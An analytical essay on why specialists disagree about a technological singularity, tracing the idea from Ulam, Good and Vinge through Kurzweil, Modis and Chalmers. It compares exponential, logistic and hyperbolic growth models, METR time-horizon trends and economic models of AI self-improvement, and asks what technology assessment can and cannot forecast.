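# Why Experts Disagree About a Technological Singularity, and Whether Technology Assessment Can Anticipate One

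## What a singularity is said to be, and what technology assessment does

The technological singularity is a hypothesised point at which accelerating technology, usually through greater-than-human intelligence, changes human affairs in ways no one can now foresee. Mathematicians and computer scientists have discussed the idea since the 1950s. Some expect the event within decades, while others think it will never come or find the idea too confused to judge. Technology assessment is the organised study of a technology's likely consequences to inform public decisions, and several legislatures have kept offices for it since the 1970s. A singularity would be hard for such an office to assess because specialists who look at the same evidence reach opposite conclusions. They disagree partly about machines and economies, and partly about what the word "singularity" means.

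### Radical and incremental inventions

A radical invention differs from earlier technology in its performance, principles or uses, while an incremental improvement makes an existing technology better in ways its makers already understand. The first transistor, built in 1947, was radical because it controlled electric current inside a solid crystal instead of the heated vacuum tubes engineers had used until then. Chip makers have since spent decades shrinking the transistor, the tiny switch from which they build processors, and each smaller generation is an incremental improvement.

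An invention can pass one of the three tests and fail another. The transistor worked on a new principle but did an old job, and an engineer in 1948 who looked only at performance could fairly have thought it a modest device. Two assessors can therefore agree on every fact about an invention and still disagree on whether it is radical. Their answer also depends on the scale at which they look. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) summarises the view of the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, who treats the shrinking of transistors as one "paradigm", which gives exponential growth until its potential runs out. A fundamentally different approach then takes over and the growth continues, so on this view each break is part of a smooth curve.

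### Where the idea came from

The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam put the word "singularity" into print in *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), an obituary of his friend and fellow mathematician. He recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not continue. This single sentence in a long memoir gives no date or mechanism, does not mention machines that outthink people, and leaves unclear which of the two men chose the words. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016), a report for policy makers, states that von Neumann forecast the singularity's arrival, a stronger claim than Ulam's sentence supports.

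Seven years later, the statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism. Good (1965) opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one. Good called the resulting runaway improvement an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine before 2000.

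Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, joined Ulam's word to Good's mechanism. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, told a symposium sponsored by NASA that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and that beyond its arrival our present models would fail. He listed four routes to it:

- computers that "wake up";
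- large networks that do so together with their users;
- links between person and computer so close that the user counts as superhuman;
- biological improvement of the human brain.

Vinge also noticed that his subject differed from von Neumann's. Over thirty-five years, a remark about the pace of change had become a claim about a particular cause. Vinge wrote that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of normal progress, whereas he himself considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Without it, there would only be "a glut of technical riches".

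### Three components, and an argument over which three

Eden, a computer scientist who had spent years collecting essays for and against the idea of a singularity, concluded that every careful account of one occurring by mid-century shares three components.

*Acceleration* means that some quantity grows at an increasing rate. The quantity is machine intelligence for Good, computations per second per dollar for Kurzweil, and economic output for others.

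*Discontinuity* is a turning point in human history that lasts hours in some accounts and decades in others. Eden compares it to the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary beyond which an outside observer can see nothing.

*Superintelligence* is a level of intellect so far above ours that measures such as IQ stop meaning anything.

Eden notes that an earlier version of this definition, which he wrote with others, left out superintelligence because they thought it was implied. A critical paper, *Against the singularity hypothesis*, follows that earlier work and also lists three components, but they are a quantity, accelerated growth in that quantity, and a resulting discontinuity. Because both lists have three components, a reader could easily think they are the same.

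An account of the singularity can also include some of these components without the others. The physicist Eric Chaisson, whose work Eden discusses, accepts acceleration and superintelligence but denies the discontinuity. He argues that, on a cosmic scale, smarter-than-human minds would matter no more than earlier jumps in complexity did. Sandberg describes a case without acceleration, in which machine intelligence rises at a constant rate from far below the human level. People are poor at telling one low level from another, so for a long time they see little happening. When the machines then pass through and beyond the narrow range in which humans differ from one another, observers would report a sudden leap. Sandberg lists this case as a singularity, and if it counts as one, Eden's "every careful account" is too strong.

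### One word, several hypotheses

Sandberg, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, found nine meanings of the term in the literature. They call for quite different evidence.

| Meaning | What it claims | What an assessor would have to examine |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it | Long-run growth data |
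| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the making of better technology | Whether new tools shorten development |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | How much each improvement helps with the next |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Technology creates smarter-than-human minds | Whether such minds are possible, and how to build them |
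| Prediction horizon | Rapid change or superhuman minds make the future unpredictable from what we now know | What forecasters can and cannot foresee |
| Phase transition | Life or society shifts to a new form of organisation | Earlier transitions in biology and history |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection brings rising payoffs and rising instability, then a crisis | Signs of instability in large systems |
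| Inflexion point | Growth follows an S-shaped curve, and the singularity is where speeding up turns into slowing down | Where on the curve we are |
| Infinite progress | The rate of progress in some field becomes infinite in finite time | Sandberg knows of few people, if any, who find this plausible |

Some of these exclude each other, since change slows after an inflexion point but not under accelerating change. Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI, sorted the discussion into three schools and treated a similar conflict as central. The "accelerating change" school in its strong form holds that technology follows smooth curves and is therefore predictable, while Vinge's "event horizon" school holds that the future is unpredictable past a certain point. Sandberg adds that a singularity may be local, with one group pulling ahead, or global, and that it may happen on the timescale of computers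 or of history.

A little mathematics shows how close two of the meanings can lie. Economists who model the growth of knowledge often write

$$\frac{dX}{dt} = g\,X^{\varphi}$$

where X is the stock of knowledge, g is a constant, and the exponent φ measures how strongly existing knowledge helps in finding more. If φ equals 1, growth is exponential and goes on for ever without a break. If φ is above 1, X reaches infinity at a definite date. If φ is below 1, growth is slower than exponential. Now start with X = 1 and g = 0.02 a year. After 25 years X stands at about 1.56 for φ = ½, at 1.65 for φ = 1 and at 2.0 for φ = 2. After 50 years the first two have reached 2.25 and 2.72, and the third has gone to infinity. With noisy data, an observer at year 25 would struggle to tell the first two apart and might well be unsure of the third. Sandberg does not take the infinity literally. He thinks that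 some factor outside the model would step in first, and that the equation may still describe the years before.

Accounts of a singularity differ most over whether it centres on machines or people. Eden separates a singularity of artificial superintelligence, which writers often describe as a threat to human existence, from a singularity of enhanced humans, in which people merge with their technology and overcome disease and ageing. Vinge discussed both in one essay and guessed that amplifying human intelligence would be easier. Assessors who disagree about whether the singularity would be a catastrophe or a triumph may therefore each be right, because they may be describing different events.

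### What technology assessment is

Philip Yeager, who worked for the American congressman Emilio Daddario, introduced the term "technology assessment" in 1966, according to *A Companion to the Philosophy of Technology*. Daddario wanted Congress to have an agency that would identify the consequences of new technologies early enough to limit the bad ones and promote the good ones. The Technology Assessment Act of 1972 created one, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). The Act, reprinted in OTA's *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, gave the agency the basic function of providing "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of applications of technology. These included physical, biological, economic, social and political effects, according to a summary by the Congressional Research Service (1972).

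The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was the slow, thorough one among the congressional agencies. Its own *The OTA Legacy* contrasts it with the General Accounting Office, which mainly evaluated programmes already running, and the Congressional Research Service, which answered legislators' questions quickly. OTA drew scientists from many disciplines into each study. Its reports typically set out options and the likely consequences of each, without recommending one. OTA had published more than 700 reports by the time Congress closed it, for political reasons, on 29 September 1995.

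Since 2002 Congress has tried to build up a technology assessment capability inside the General Accounting Office, now the Government Accountability Office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020). But the centre of the field moved to Europe, where the European Parliament and several national parliaments, including those of Britain, France and Germany, have their own assessment bodies. The practice also changed. In *Three philosophical perspectives on the relation between technology and society*, the philosopher Ibo van de Poel contrasts traditional assessment, which aimed to predict consequences, with newer forms such as constructive technology assessment, which tell designers about expected consequences while they can still change the product.

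The wording of the 1972 Act matters for a singularity because it refers to *applications* of technology. A team can study the applications of a dam or a new drug, but not those of an ultraintelligent machine, because nobody has yet applied one to anything.

### The links in an assessment

Whatever its method, a technology assessment has to answer a series of questions: whether the technology is feasible, when it will arrive, how capable it will be, how widely people will use it, what effects that use will have, and whether those effects are good or bad. Each answer depends on the one before, so an early mistake affects all the later answers.

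Every link is weak for a singularity. On feasibility and timing, for example, Vinge reports on a 1992 workshop where specialists compared the computers of the day with the human brain. A minority thought the largest machines were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another minority conjectured that single neurons do far more computing than most people assume, which could leave the machines short by a factor of ten billion. Most accepted an estimate of ten to forty years to parity. The highest and lowest estimates of the gap differed by a factor of ten million, even though the specialists were all considering the same computers and the same neuroscience.

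The question of capability is just as unsettled. Vinge distinguishes a mind that runs faster than a human one from a mind that is better in kind, and doubts that the first tells us much about the second. He suggests that a dog's mind run at high speed for a thousand years might never arrive at a human insight. The last questions in the chain concern values rather than facts. Good thought human survival depended on the ultraintelligent machine, and Vinge named human extinction as one of its possible results.

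### Background models

An assessor who lacks evidence for a link still has to make an assumption about it. That assumption usually comes from a background model, the assessor's general and often unstated picture of how technology develops and affects society. Van de Poel describes three such models.

In the first picture, technology is an *autonomous force*. It develops by its own laws, with little or no room for human choice, and determines what becomes of society. Optimists and pessimists can share this picture and differ only in how they judge the outcome, which optimists see as progress and pessimists as domination or ruin.

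In the second view, technology is a *human construct*. People shape it according to their interests and values, and a different design would embed different values. So it makes more sense to judge technologies one at a time than to judge technology as a whole.

In the third picture, technology and society *co-evolve*, and neither determines the other. Some parts of a technology become very hard to change because organisations, investments and habits have grown up around them, and new technology always has unplanned consequences. Van de Poel prefers this picture, though he admits it is hard to show that it is more accurate. He also treats all three as figures of speech, which suggests that one person may use more than one of them.

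Suppose that a laboratory demonstrates a machine that can do all the work of a computer designer. We would then know that the machine is feasible and roughly what it can do, but not how widely firms will be using it in ten years. An assessor with the first picture would reason that any firm that holds back will lose to one that doesn't, conclude that the machine will be used everywhere, and advise the government to prepare. With the second picture, the same assessor would see that choices about licences, liability and the machine's design are still to be made, and would offer a set of options. With the third, the assessor would expect firms and the machine to change each other in ways no study can list beforehand, and would advise introducing the machine gradually, with small trials, before anyone comes to depend on it.

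Vinge's essay moves from feasibility to arrival in a single line: "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will." He argued that even if every government feared it, they would not stop it, because the economic and military advantage of each advance is too great and a ban would only ensure that someone else got there first. This argument relies on the first picture. A few paragraphs later, he writes that we are the initiators and have the freedom to set the initial conditions, which fits the second picture.

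## The view that technology accelerates by a regular law

Vinge argued that rivalry between firms and states would lead to a singularity regardless of what anyone wanted. Some writers go further and hold that technology accelerates by a law so regular that an assessor can plot it and read the date of a singularity from the graph. If they are right, the singularity is feasible and fairly near, no government can do much to stop it, and the task of technology assessment is to help people prepare. These writers differ over what causes the acceleration and which curve it follows. The choice of curve matters more, because two curves that nearly match over the past can give completely different forecasts.

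### Henry Adams and the coal curve

The American historian Henry Adams stated such a law half a century before Ulam's obituary. In *A Law of Acceleration*, Adams (1904) measured progress by the world's coal output and estimated that the power people got from coal had doubled roughly every ten years between 1840 and 1900. He checked this rate against ocean steamers. In 1905 a passenger could hire the use of 30,000 horsepower to cross the ocean, and halving that figure every ten years gives 234 horsepower for 1835, which Adams thought accurate enough.

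Henry Adams had no statistics for the years before about 1820. He suggested a doubling every 25 or 50 years for the eighteenth century, but allowed that theory "may assume what it likes" for that period. He then proposed that progress grows by squares, because the formula was simple and convenient, though he admitted that any other would do as well. He had figures for less than a century and guessed the rest, back to the Stone Age. He still concluded that every American who lived into the year 2000 would know how to control unlimited power.

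Five years later Adams put dates on the law in "The Rule of Phase Applied to History", an essay in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*. He divided history into phases, each moving at the square of the average speed of the one before. If the religious phase has a value of 36, the mechanical phase that began in 1600 has 1,296, and the next has about 1.7 million, which he called "a straight line to infinity". Each phase also lasts only the square root of the number of years in the one before. A mechanical phase of 300 years is therefore followed by an electric phase of about seventeen and a half years and an "ethereal" phase of about four, after which thought reaches the limit of its possibilities in 1921. Adams saw that if the mechanical phase lasted a hundred years longer, as it might, the end would come in about 2025. He called the difference negligible, and it does barely change the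 length of the last phase, but it moves the end by more than a century.

The square root causes a worse problem, because its result depends on the unit of time. Taking the square root of 300 years gives an electric phase of 17 years. Measuring the same period as 3,600 months gives 60 months, or five years, and measuring it as three centuries gives 173 years. Nothing in history makes the year the right unit, so the law does not give a definite date.

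Adams gave dates, but he was unsure of the outcome. In 1904 he wrote that the human mind might pass into a new equilibrium like a comet rounding the sun, break up like a meteor, or reach its limits of growth like a vegetable. The possibility that growth has limits later became the main objection to the view that technology accelerates by a regular law.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

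Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, had better data than Adams and also proposed a mechanism. He plotted computing speed per $1,000 for 49 machines, starting with the calculators used in the 1890 American census. This measure doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote. Over that period, engineers moved from electromechanical calculators to relays, then to vacuum tubes, single transistors and finally integrated circuits.

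Each of these technologies follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then fast, then hardly at all. Growth continues because engineers switch to the next technology. Moore's Law describes only the latest S-curve. It is the observation by Gordon Moore of the chip maker Intel that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Kurzweil expected Moore's Law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

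A chain of S-curves adds up to exponential growth only if each new technology arrives soon enough and brings a large enough improvement. If each technology lasts twenty years and improves performance a thousandfold, performance doubles about every two years. If the next technology takes forty years to arrive, or brings only a tenfold improvement, growth falls below the exponential curve. The S-curve of today's technology can't be used to predict when its successor will come or how much it will improve. The law therefore rests on four past transitions between technologies in one industry, and on Kurzweil's reasons for expecting more.

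His main reason is feedback, since engineers use each generation of tools to build the next. He writes V for the power of a computer at a given cost and W for the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows in proportion to V. That gives ordinary exponential growth. He then adds that spending on computers also grows exponentially, at some rate n, so that

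$$\frac{dW}{dt} = c\,e^{nt}\,W \qquad\text{and so}\qquad W = W_0\exp\!\left(\frac{c}{n}\left(e^{nt}-1\right)\right)$$

This is a double exponential, in which the growth rate grows exponentially. Kurzweil's essay gives a different solution, with the square of time in the exponent, which grows more slowly. But the curve he fits to the twentieth-century machines is a true double exponential, so the error does not affect his dates. On that curve, $1,000 buys the computing power of one human brain around 2023 and of all human brains around 2049. A more serious doubt is whether c is constant, as Kurzweil assumes. If it is, a given amount of computing adds the same amount to knowledge however much people already know.

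Kurzweil also applies the law to technology as a whole, and claims that the rate of progress doubles every decade. In the essay, he describes a panel where a Nobel laureate said that self-replicating machines built on the scale of molecules would not appear for a hundred years. Kurzweil replied that this was a reasonable estimate at the current rate of progress, but that with the rate rising, the work would take 25 calendar years. The two men agreed on how much progress was needed, so the 75-year gap between their estimates came from their different assumptions about its rate.

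Some technology executives share this belief with futurists. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, identify it in Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who has written of "Moore's Law for everything", and in Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI.

### Three growth curves

Three equations cover most of what the two sides argue about. In each, X is the quantity that grows, such as computing speed or the number of inventions.

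$$\text{Exponential:}\quad \frac{dX}{dt} = rX \qquad X = X_0e^{rt}$$

$$\text{Logistic:}\quad \frac{dX}{dt} = rX\left(1-\frac{X}{K}\right) \qquad X = \frac{K}{1+\left(\frac{K}{X_0}-1\right)e^{-rt}}$$

$$\text{Hyperbolic:}\quad \frac{dX}{dt} = aX^{1+z},\; z>0 \qquad X = \frac{X_0}{\left(1-z\,a\,X_0^{z}\,t\right)^{1/z}}$$

The logistic curve is an S-curve with a ceiling of K. Its equation differs from the exponential one only by the factor in brackets. While X is far below K, that factor is almost 1, so the two equations are nearly the same. The table shows three quantities that start at 1 and at first double every two years.

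| Year | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling of 1,000 | Logistic, ceiling of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32 | 31 | 32 |
| 14 | 128 | 114 | 128 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 506 | 1,023 |
| 30 | 32,768 | 970 | 31,728 |
| 40 | 1,048,576 | 999 | 511,856 |

After ten years the lowest value is only 3 per cent below the highest, and few measurements of technology are precise enough to detect that difference. An analyst with ten years of data could not tell whether growth has a ceiling or, if it does, whether the ceiling is a thousand or a million. The analyst could tell only after growth had begun to slow.

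When φ is above 1, the economists' equation for the growth of knowledge gives a hyperbola. Of the three curves, only the hyperbola reaches infinity at a definite date, because its doubling times shrink fast enough to add up to a finite total. An exponential takes the same time for every doubling, so infinitely many doublings take forever. On a hyperbola with z equal to 1, each doubling takes half as long as the last. If the first takes 20 years, the next takes 10, then 5, then 2.5, and infinitely many doublings fit into 40 years. Kurzweil's double exponential lies in between, because its doubling times also shrink, but too slowly to add up to a finite total.

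Kurzweil's law contains no mathematical singularity, and he does not claim one. In his 2001 essay, he writes that growth rates "remain finite", and in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (Kurzweil, 2006), he explains that "singularity" refers to an event horizon, not a point of infinity.

### When inventions combine

One well-known argument for expecting a hyperbola starts from the economist Brian Arthur's suggestion that inventors make new things mainly by combining old ones. If N inventions exist and every pair is equally likely to yield a new one, doubling N roughly quadruples the number of pairs. The rate of invention then rises with the square of N, as in the hyperbolic equation with z equal to 1.

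In *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation*, Solé, Amor and Valverde (2014) compared this idea with American patents filed between 1835 and 2010. They tried different singularity dates on the data from 1980 onward, and 2027 fitted best, with z at about 1.14.

The rest of the patent record makes the date look much less solid. During the industrial revolution the rate of patenting rose in proportion to N, which is exponential growth. From then until late in the twentieth century it rose only with the square root of N, which is slower than exponential and never leads to a singularity. It outpaced N only in the last stretch. (The article's text gives the exponent there as 2 and a caption gives it as 3/2, but either would produce a singularity.) An analyst who had done the same analysis in 1980 would have reported that inventive growth was slowing. The three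 researchers write that deciding which part of the series to fit is far from simple, partly because changes at the patent office affected the numbers.

Their more lasting result concerns forgetting. Suppose that each new invention combines k old ones, and that inventors become less likely to use an old invention as newer ones pile up on top of it. If the likelihood falls as a power γ of the number of newer inventions, old ideas fade without ever quite vanishing, and

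$$\frac{dN}{dt} \propto N^{(1-\gamma)k}$$

A singularity then requires k to be greater than 1/(1−γ). Inventors who combine two things at a time will produce a singularity only if γ is below ½. If γ is 0.6, they have to combine at least three at a time.

If the likelihood falls exponentially, there is no singularity for any k. Inventors then effectively draw on a fixed-size pool of recent inventions, which yields new inventions at a constant rate, so N eventually grows linearly. Solé and colleagues describe the forgotten inventions as an expanding "black hole" at the centre of technology. The early part of the curve still looks hyperbolic because there is little to forget at first, so fitting a hyperbola to it would give a false date for a singularity.

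This result depends on measuring an invention's age by the number of inventions made since. If inventors instead forgot whatever was more than thirty years old, a fast enough burst of invention could outpace forgetting, since nearly all inventions would be recent, and the singularity would be possible again. Patent citations show which earlier inventions a new one draws on, so researchers could use them to find out which kind of forgetting is closer to the truth. That would be more useful to an assessor than fitting another curve to the total number of inventions.

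### Modis and the ceiling

Theodore Modis, a physicist who became a professional forecaster, thinks everything that grows under competition meets a limit. In *The Singularity Myth*, a hostile review of Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, Modis (2006) argued that nothing in nature follows a pure exponential and that even an explosion has a beginning, a middle and an end.

Modis also criticized Kurzweil's data. Kurzweil's book opens with graphs of milestones from the big bang to the internet, which he took from two of Modis's own articles. Those articles drew on fourteen lists. Modis had supplied the dates for one list himself and filled another with his own guesses, and only one of the fourteen covered the whole span with dates of its own. Kurzweil then added an average of thirteen of the lists as if it were a new one, and claimed fifteen independent sources. If Modis describes his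 own data correctly, the cosmic version of the law has very little evidence behind it. The criticism does not affect the record of computing speeds, which does not depend on those lists.

The two men also disagree over the "knee" of the curve, the point where growth starts to look explosive. Kurzweil believes we are near it. Modis replies that an exponential has no knee, and he shows the apparent bend moving from year 70 to year 7 as he magnifies the vertical scale of a single curve. He is right, so anyone who wants to date a singularity from an exponential must choose a threshold on other grounds. Kurzweil uses the computing power of human brains. He thinks errors in this threshold matter little, because with annual doubling even a thousandfold error shifts the date by only ten years. The ten-million-fold disagreement at the workshop Vinge described would shift it by about 23 years.

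Having shown that the knee is a matter of judgement, Modis goes on to use it. He asks how far below the ceiling growth stood when people first noticed an explosion:

- World population was at 28 per cent of an expected ceiling of nine billion if the explosion began in 1950, and at 8 per cent if it began in the seventeenth century.
- American oil production, added up over the years, was at 10 per cent.
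- The number of transistors on a chip was at about 3 per cent, if five more doublings remained.

From these cases he infers that the ceiling is always less than a hundred times as high as the knee. Supercomputers would then level off below 10²⁵ operations a second, whereas Kurzweil forecasts 10⁵⁰ and beyond. But two of the three ceilings were themselves forecasts, and each case is a single S-curve. Kurzweil already grants that single S-curves flatten. He claims that another one follows, which the hundredfold rule does not address.

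According to Fisher and Severini, Kurzweil answers that he and Modis disagree only about how long the S-curves will take to level off. In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil had already accepted that matter and energy ultimately limit computing, though he didn't expect this to become an issue for a couple of centuries. Both men therefore expect a ceiling but disagree about its height, K, which is the number hardest to estimate from early data.

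Modis's own forecasts give some idea of how well his method finds K. Fisher and Severini report that in 2005 he fitted an S-curve to the spread of the internet and expected use to settle at about 72 per cent of the population, whereas about 92 per cent of Americans now use it. They add that he offered the figure as a rough notion. The abstract of his 2005 paper, *The end of the internet rush*, gives 68 per cent for the United States, not 72. It also says that the boom years are over and that significant growth outside the US and Europe must wait a couple of decades. The 72 and the 92 therefore rest on Fisher and Severini alone, but other figures also show that his forecasts were too low. Asymco's *On the future of the internet and everything* (2014), using International Telecommunication Union data, puts American use at 81 per cent in 2012 and counts 2.5 billion users worldwide that year.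 Even if every American and European was online by then, the remaining users made up more than a fifth of the rest of the world's population, compared with the 8 per cent Modis gave in 2005.

Asymco's graphs also show that adoption in nearly every country roughly followed a logistic curve. Modis had the right shape but set the ceiling too low, even though adoption cannot exceed 100 per cent. Technological capability has no such built-in maximum, so his estimates of its ceiling, K, deserve even less trust.

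### One table, several dates

The same problem arises with the most widely quoted trend in current AI. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures their time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a system completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reported that the horizon had doubled every 88.6 days in the data since 2024 and every 196.5 days in the whole series since 2019.

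An assessor could use these doubling times to estimate when a system will handle a task that takes a person a working month, or 167 hours. METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, is about 12 hours. Reaching 167 hours would take 3.8 more doublings, or about 11 months at the pace since 2024 (January 2027) and about 25 months at the pace since 2019 (March 2028). These dates are rough, because the 12-hour figure follows a correction METR made to its method in March 2026, and both doubling times predate it. The correction lowered the values of recent models by up to 20 per cent, so new fits would probably show somewhat slower doubling.

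Both dates assume that growth is exponential. If the curve is instead logistic with a ceiling of 100 hours, no system would ever manage a working month. At 12 hours, its growth rate would have dropped by only 12 per cent, which is small compared with the more than twofold gap between METR's two doubling times. If instead the current doubling takes 88.6 days and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, a system would reach a working month in about December 2026, and the horizon would become infinite in July 2028. The ceiling and the 10 per cent reduction are hypothetical, but nothing in METR's table rules them out. An assessor who prefers one of these dates needs a reason from elsewhere, such as evidence that AI systems have begun to speed up AI research or that researchers are running short of something they need.

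## The view that machines will speed up their own improvement

Evidence that AI systems were speeding up AI research would give an assessor a reason to prefer the steeper of two curves. People who expect a singularity by this route base their view on a mechanism, in which machines that do research build machines that do it better, rather than on the shape of a past trend. Progress could be steady until machines take over enough of the work. Whether it then accelerates depends on how much each improvement helps with the next, and there was almost no data on that for most of the sixty years since Good's paper.

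### The argument from Good to Chalmers

Good's ultraintelligent machine would be better than people at designing machines. Since people designed it, it could design a better one, and its successor could do the same. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

At most, this shows that each machine can improve on the last, but not by how much. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10 per cent better than itself, the second designs one that is 5 per cent better than itself, and each later gain is half the one before. Every machine is better than its maker, but none is more than about 21 per cent better than the first.

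The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) set the argument out more carefully in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His premises, slightly shortened, are:

- There will be AI before long.
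- If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
- If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers concludes that there will be AI++, his term for machines far more intelligent than humans, unless something prevents it, such as a disaster or a decision not to build them. He attaches this condition to every premise. He uses "before long" to mean within centuries, a far more cautious estimate than Good's or Vinge's.

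Chalmers's argument that AI would lead to AI+ depends on how people build AI. If they used a method they could extend, such as writing better programs or running them on faster hardware, extending it would produce AI+. Some methods don't extend in this way. For example, parents create human-level intelligence by having children, but they have no obvious way to adjust the process to create greater intelligence.

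The argument depends most on the step from AI+ to AI++. Chalmers supports this step with a "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis rules out a series of shrinking improvements like the one above. His evidence is that small differences in ability between people can make a large difference to what they design. He gives the example of Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, when an average person would have invented nothing of importance. This is some evidence about the human range of ability, but it doesn't show whether the thesis still holds a thousand steps beyond that range. Chalmers himself listed diminishing returns among the possible obstacles.

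Fisher and Severini note that Chalmers distinguishes the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which machines get faster. They propose adding a "competition explosion", because Vinge's version of the argument also depends on rivals pushing each other to advance.

### A model with one crucial number

Recent economic models replace the proportionality thesis with a number that researchers can try to measure. Let S be the level of AI software, meaning how much research work AI systems can do on a fixed stock of chips. Let E be all the research effort that has gone into the software so far. The model assumes that S equals E to the power r, so that each doubling of total effort doubles the software r times. If AI systems supply all the effort, the rate at which effort accumulates is proportional to S:

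$$S = E^{r}, \qquad \frac{dE}{dt} = cS \qquad\text{and so}\qquad \frac{dS}{dt} = rc\,S^{\,2-1/r}$$

This is the same equation that economists use for the growth of knowledge, with φ = 2 − 1/r. When r is greater than 1, φ is also greater than 1, and growth is hyperbolic.

If r = 2, total effort has to grow by a factor of about 1.41 (the square root of 2) for each doubling of the software, so each doubling requires about 1.41 times as much new effort as the one before. But AI systems do twice as much work a month after each doubling, so the next one takes only 1.41/2, or about 0.71, times as long. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next four take about 8.5, 6, 4.2 and 3 months, and the whole infinite series ends after about 41 months.

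| r | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | First ten doublings together | Software becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.5 months | 3 months | 40 months | After 41 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years | Never |
| 0.5 | 24 months | 16 years | 1,023 years | Never |

At r = 1, each doubling requires twice as much new effort as the last, but the workforce has also doubled, so the pace stays constant. At r = 0.5, each doubling requires four times as much new effort while the workforce only doubles, so each takes twice as long as the last.

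Ideas get harder to find in all three cases. Even at r = 2, each doubling takes 41 per cent more effort than the last, and the loop accelerates only because the workforce has grown by 100 per cent. Showing that research has diminishing returns is therefore not enough to rule out an explosion, because the outcome depends on how fast they diminish.

The first doubling could also take much less than 12 months. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists an estimate that AI software as a whole becomes ten times more efficient each year, doubling every 3.6 months. If the first doubling took 3.6 months, the series at r = 2 would end after about a year.

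### Chips, experiments and time

The model's most serious omission is computing power. AI researchers have to test their ideas by running experiments on chips, and better software doesn't make more chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 per cent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into experiments and 10 per cent into final training runs.

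Suppose research depends equally on labour and chips. Doubling the AI workforce on a fixed stock of chips then raises effective effort by a factor of only 1.41. At r = 2, that increase just covers the extra effort the next doubling requires, so every doubling takes 12 months. The loop accelerates only when α times r is above 1, where α is the weight of labour, so with equal weights r must be above 2.

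*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), the best-known recent case for taking the loop seriously, also leaves this point open, calling the evidence on computing power mixed. On the limited data available to the paper, software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, though nobody knows whether they must. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at a much larger scale, but researchers can already extrapolate from very small ones in some cases, and more research might improve those extrapolations.

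Time is another constraint. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that growth can reach infinity at a definite date only if the "generation time", or the time taken to go once around the loop, quickly shrinks towards zero. Chan and colleagues put current training runs at three months or more. In the r = 2 example, the fifth doubling takes three months and the sixth about two, so from then on the software would have to double faster than a developer can now train a new model. Developers might avoid this limit by improving one model repeatedly after its main training run. If they couldn't, and each three-month run brought one doubling, growth would no longer reach infinity at a definite date. But the software would still improve sixteenfold a year, so a government would hardly notice the difference.

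Ord also points out that models of this type are about efficiency, not intelligence. They describe growth in the amount of AI labour, which he calls a "labour explosion". They are therefore closer to Chalmers's speed explosion than to the arrival of AI++. Ord thinks they may still give a lower bound, since the machines could also work on becoming more intelligent.

Improvement could also be uneven. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system with two necessary processes, only one of which AI can improve. If each process uses 50 units of computing power and AI cuts one's use a hundredfold, the total falls from 100 units to 50.5. Efficiency almost doubles, but further gains in that process add almost nothing. They call this a growth spurt. They also think it plausible that AI systems will improve rapidly at tasks with easily checked results, such as optimising code, well before they improve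 as much at the broader work that matters to the economy. Self-improvement of this kind could meet the mathematical condition for acceleration without bringing about anything the public would recognise as a singularity.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky

In 2008, long before anyone had measured whether machines speed up their own improvement, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about it on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Their exchange later appeared as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, in which "foom" means a sudden explosion in one machine's intelligence. They agreed that machines could transform the world and knew much the same facts about computers, but they disagreed about which facts count as evidence for an event that has never happened.

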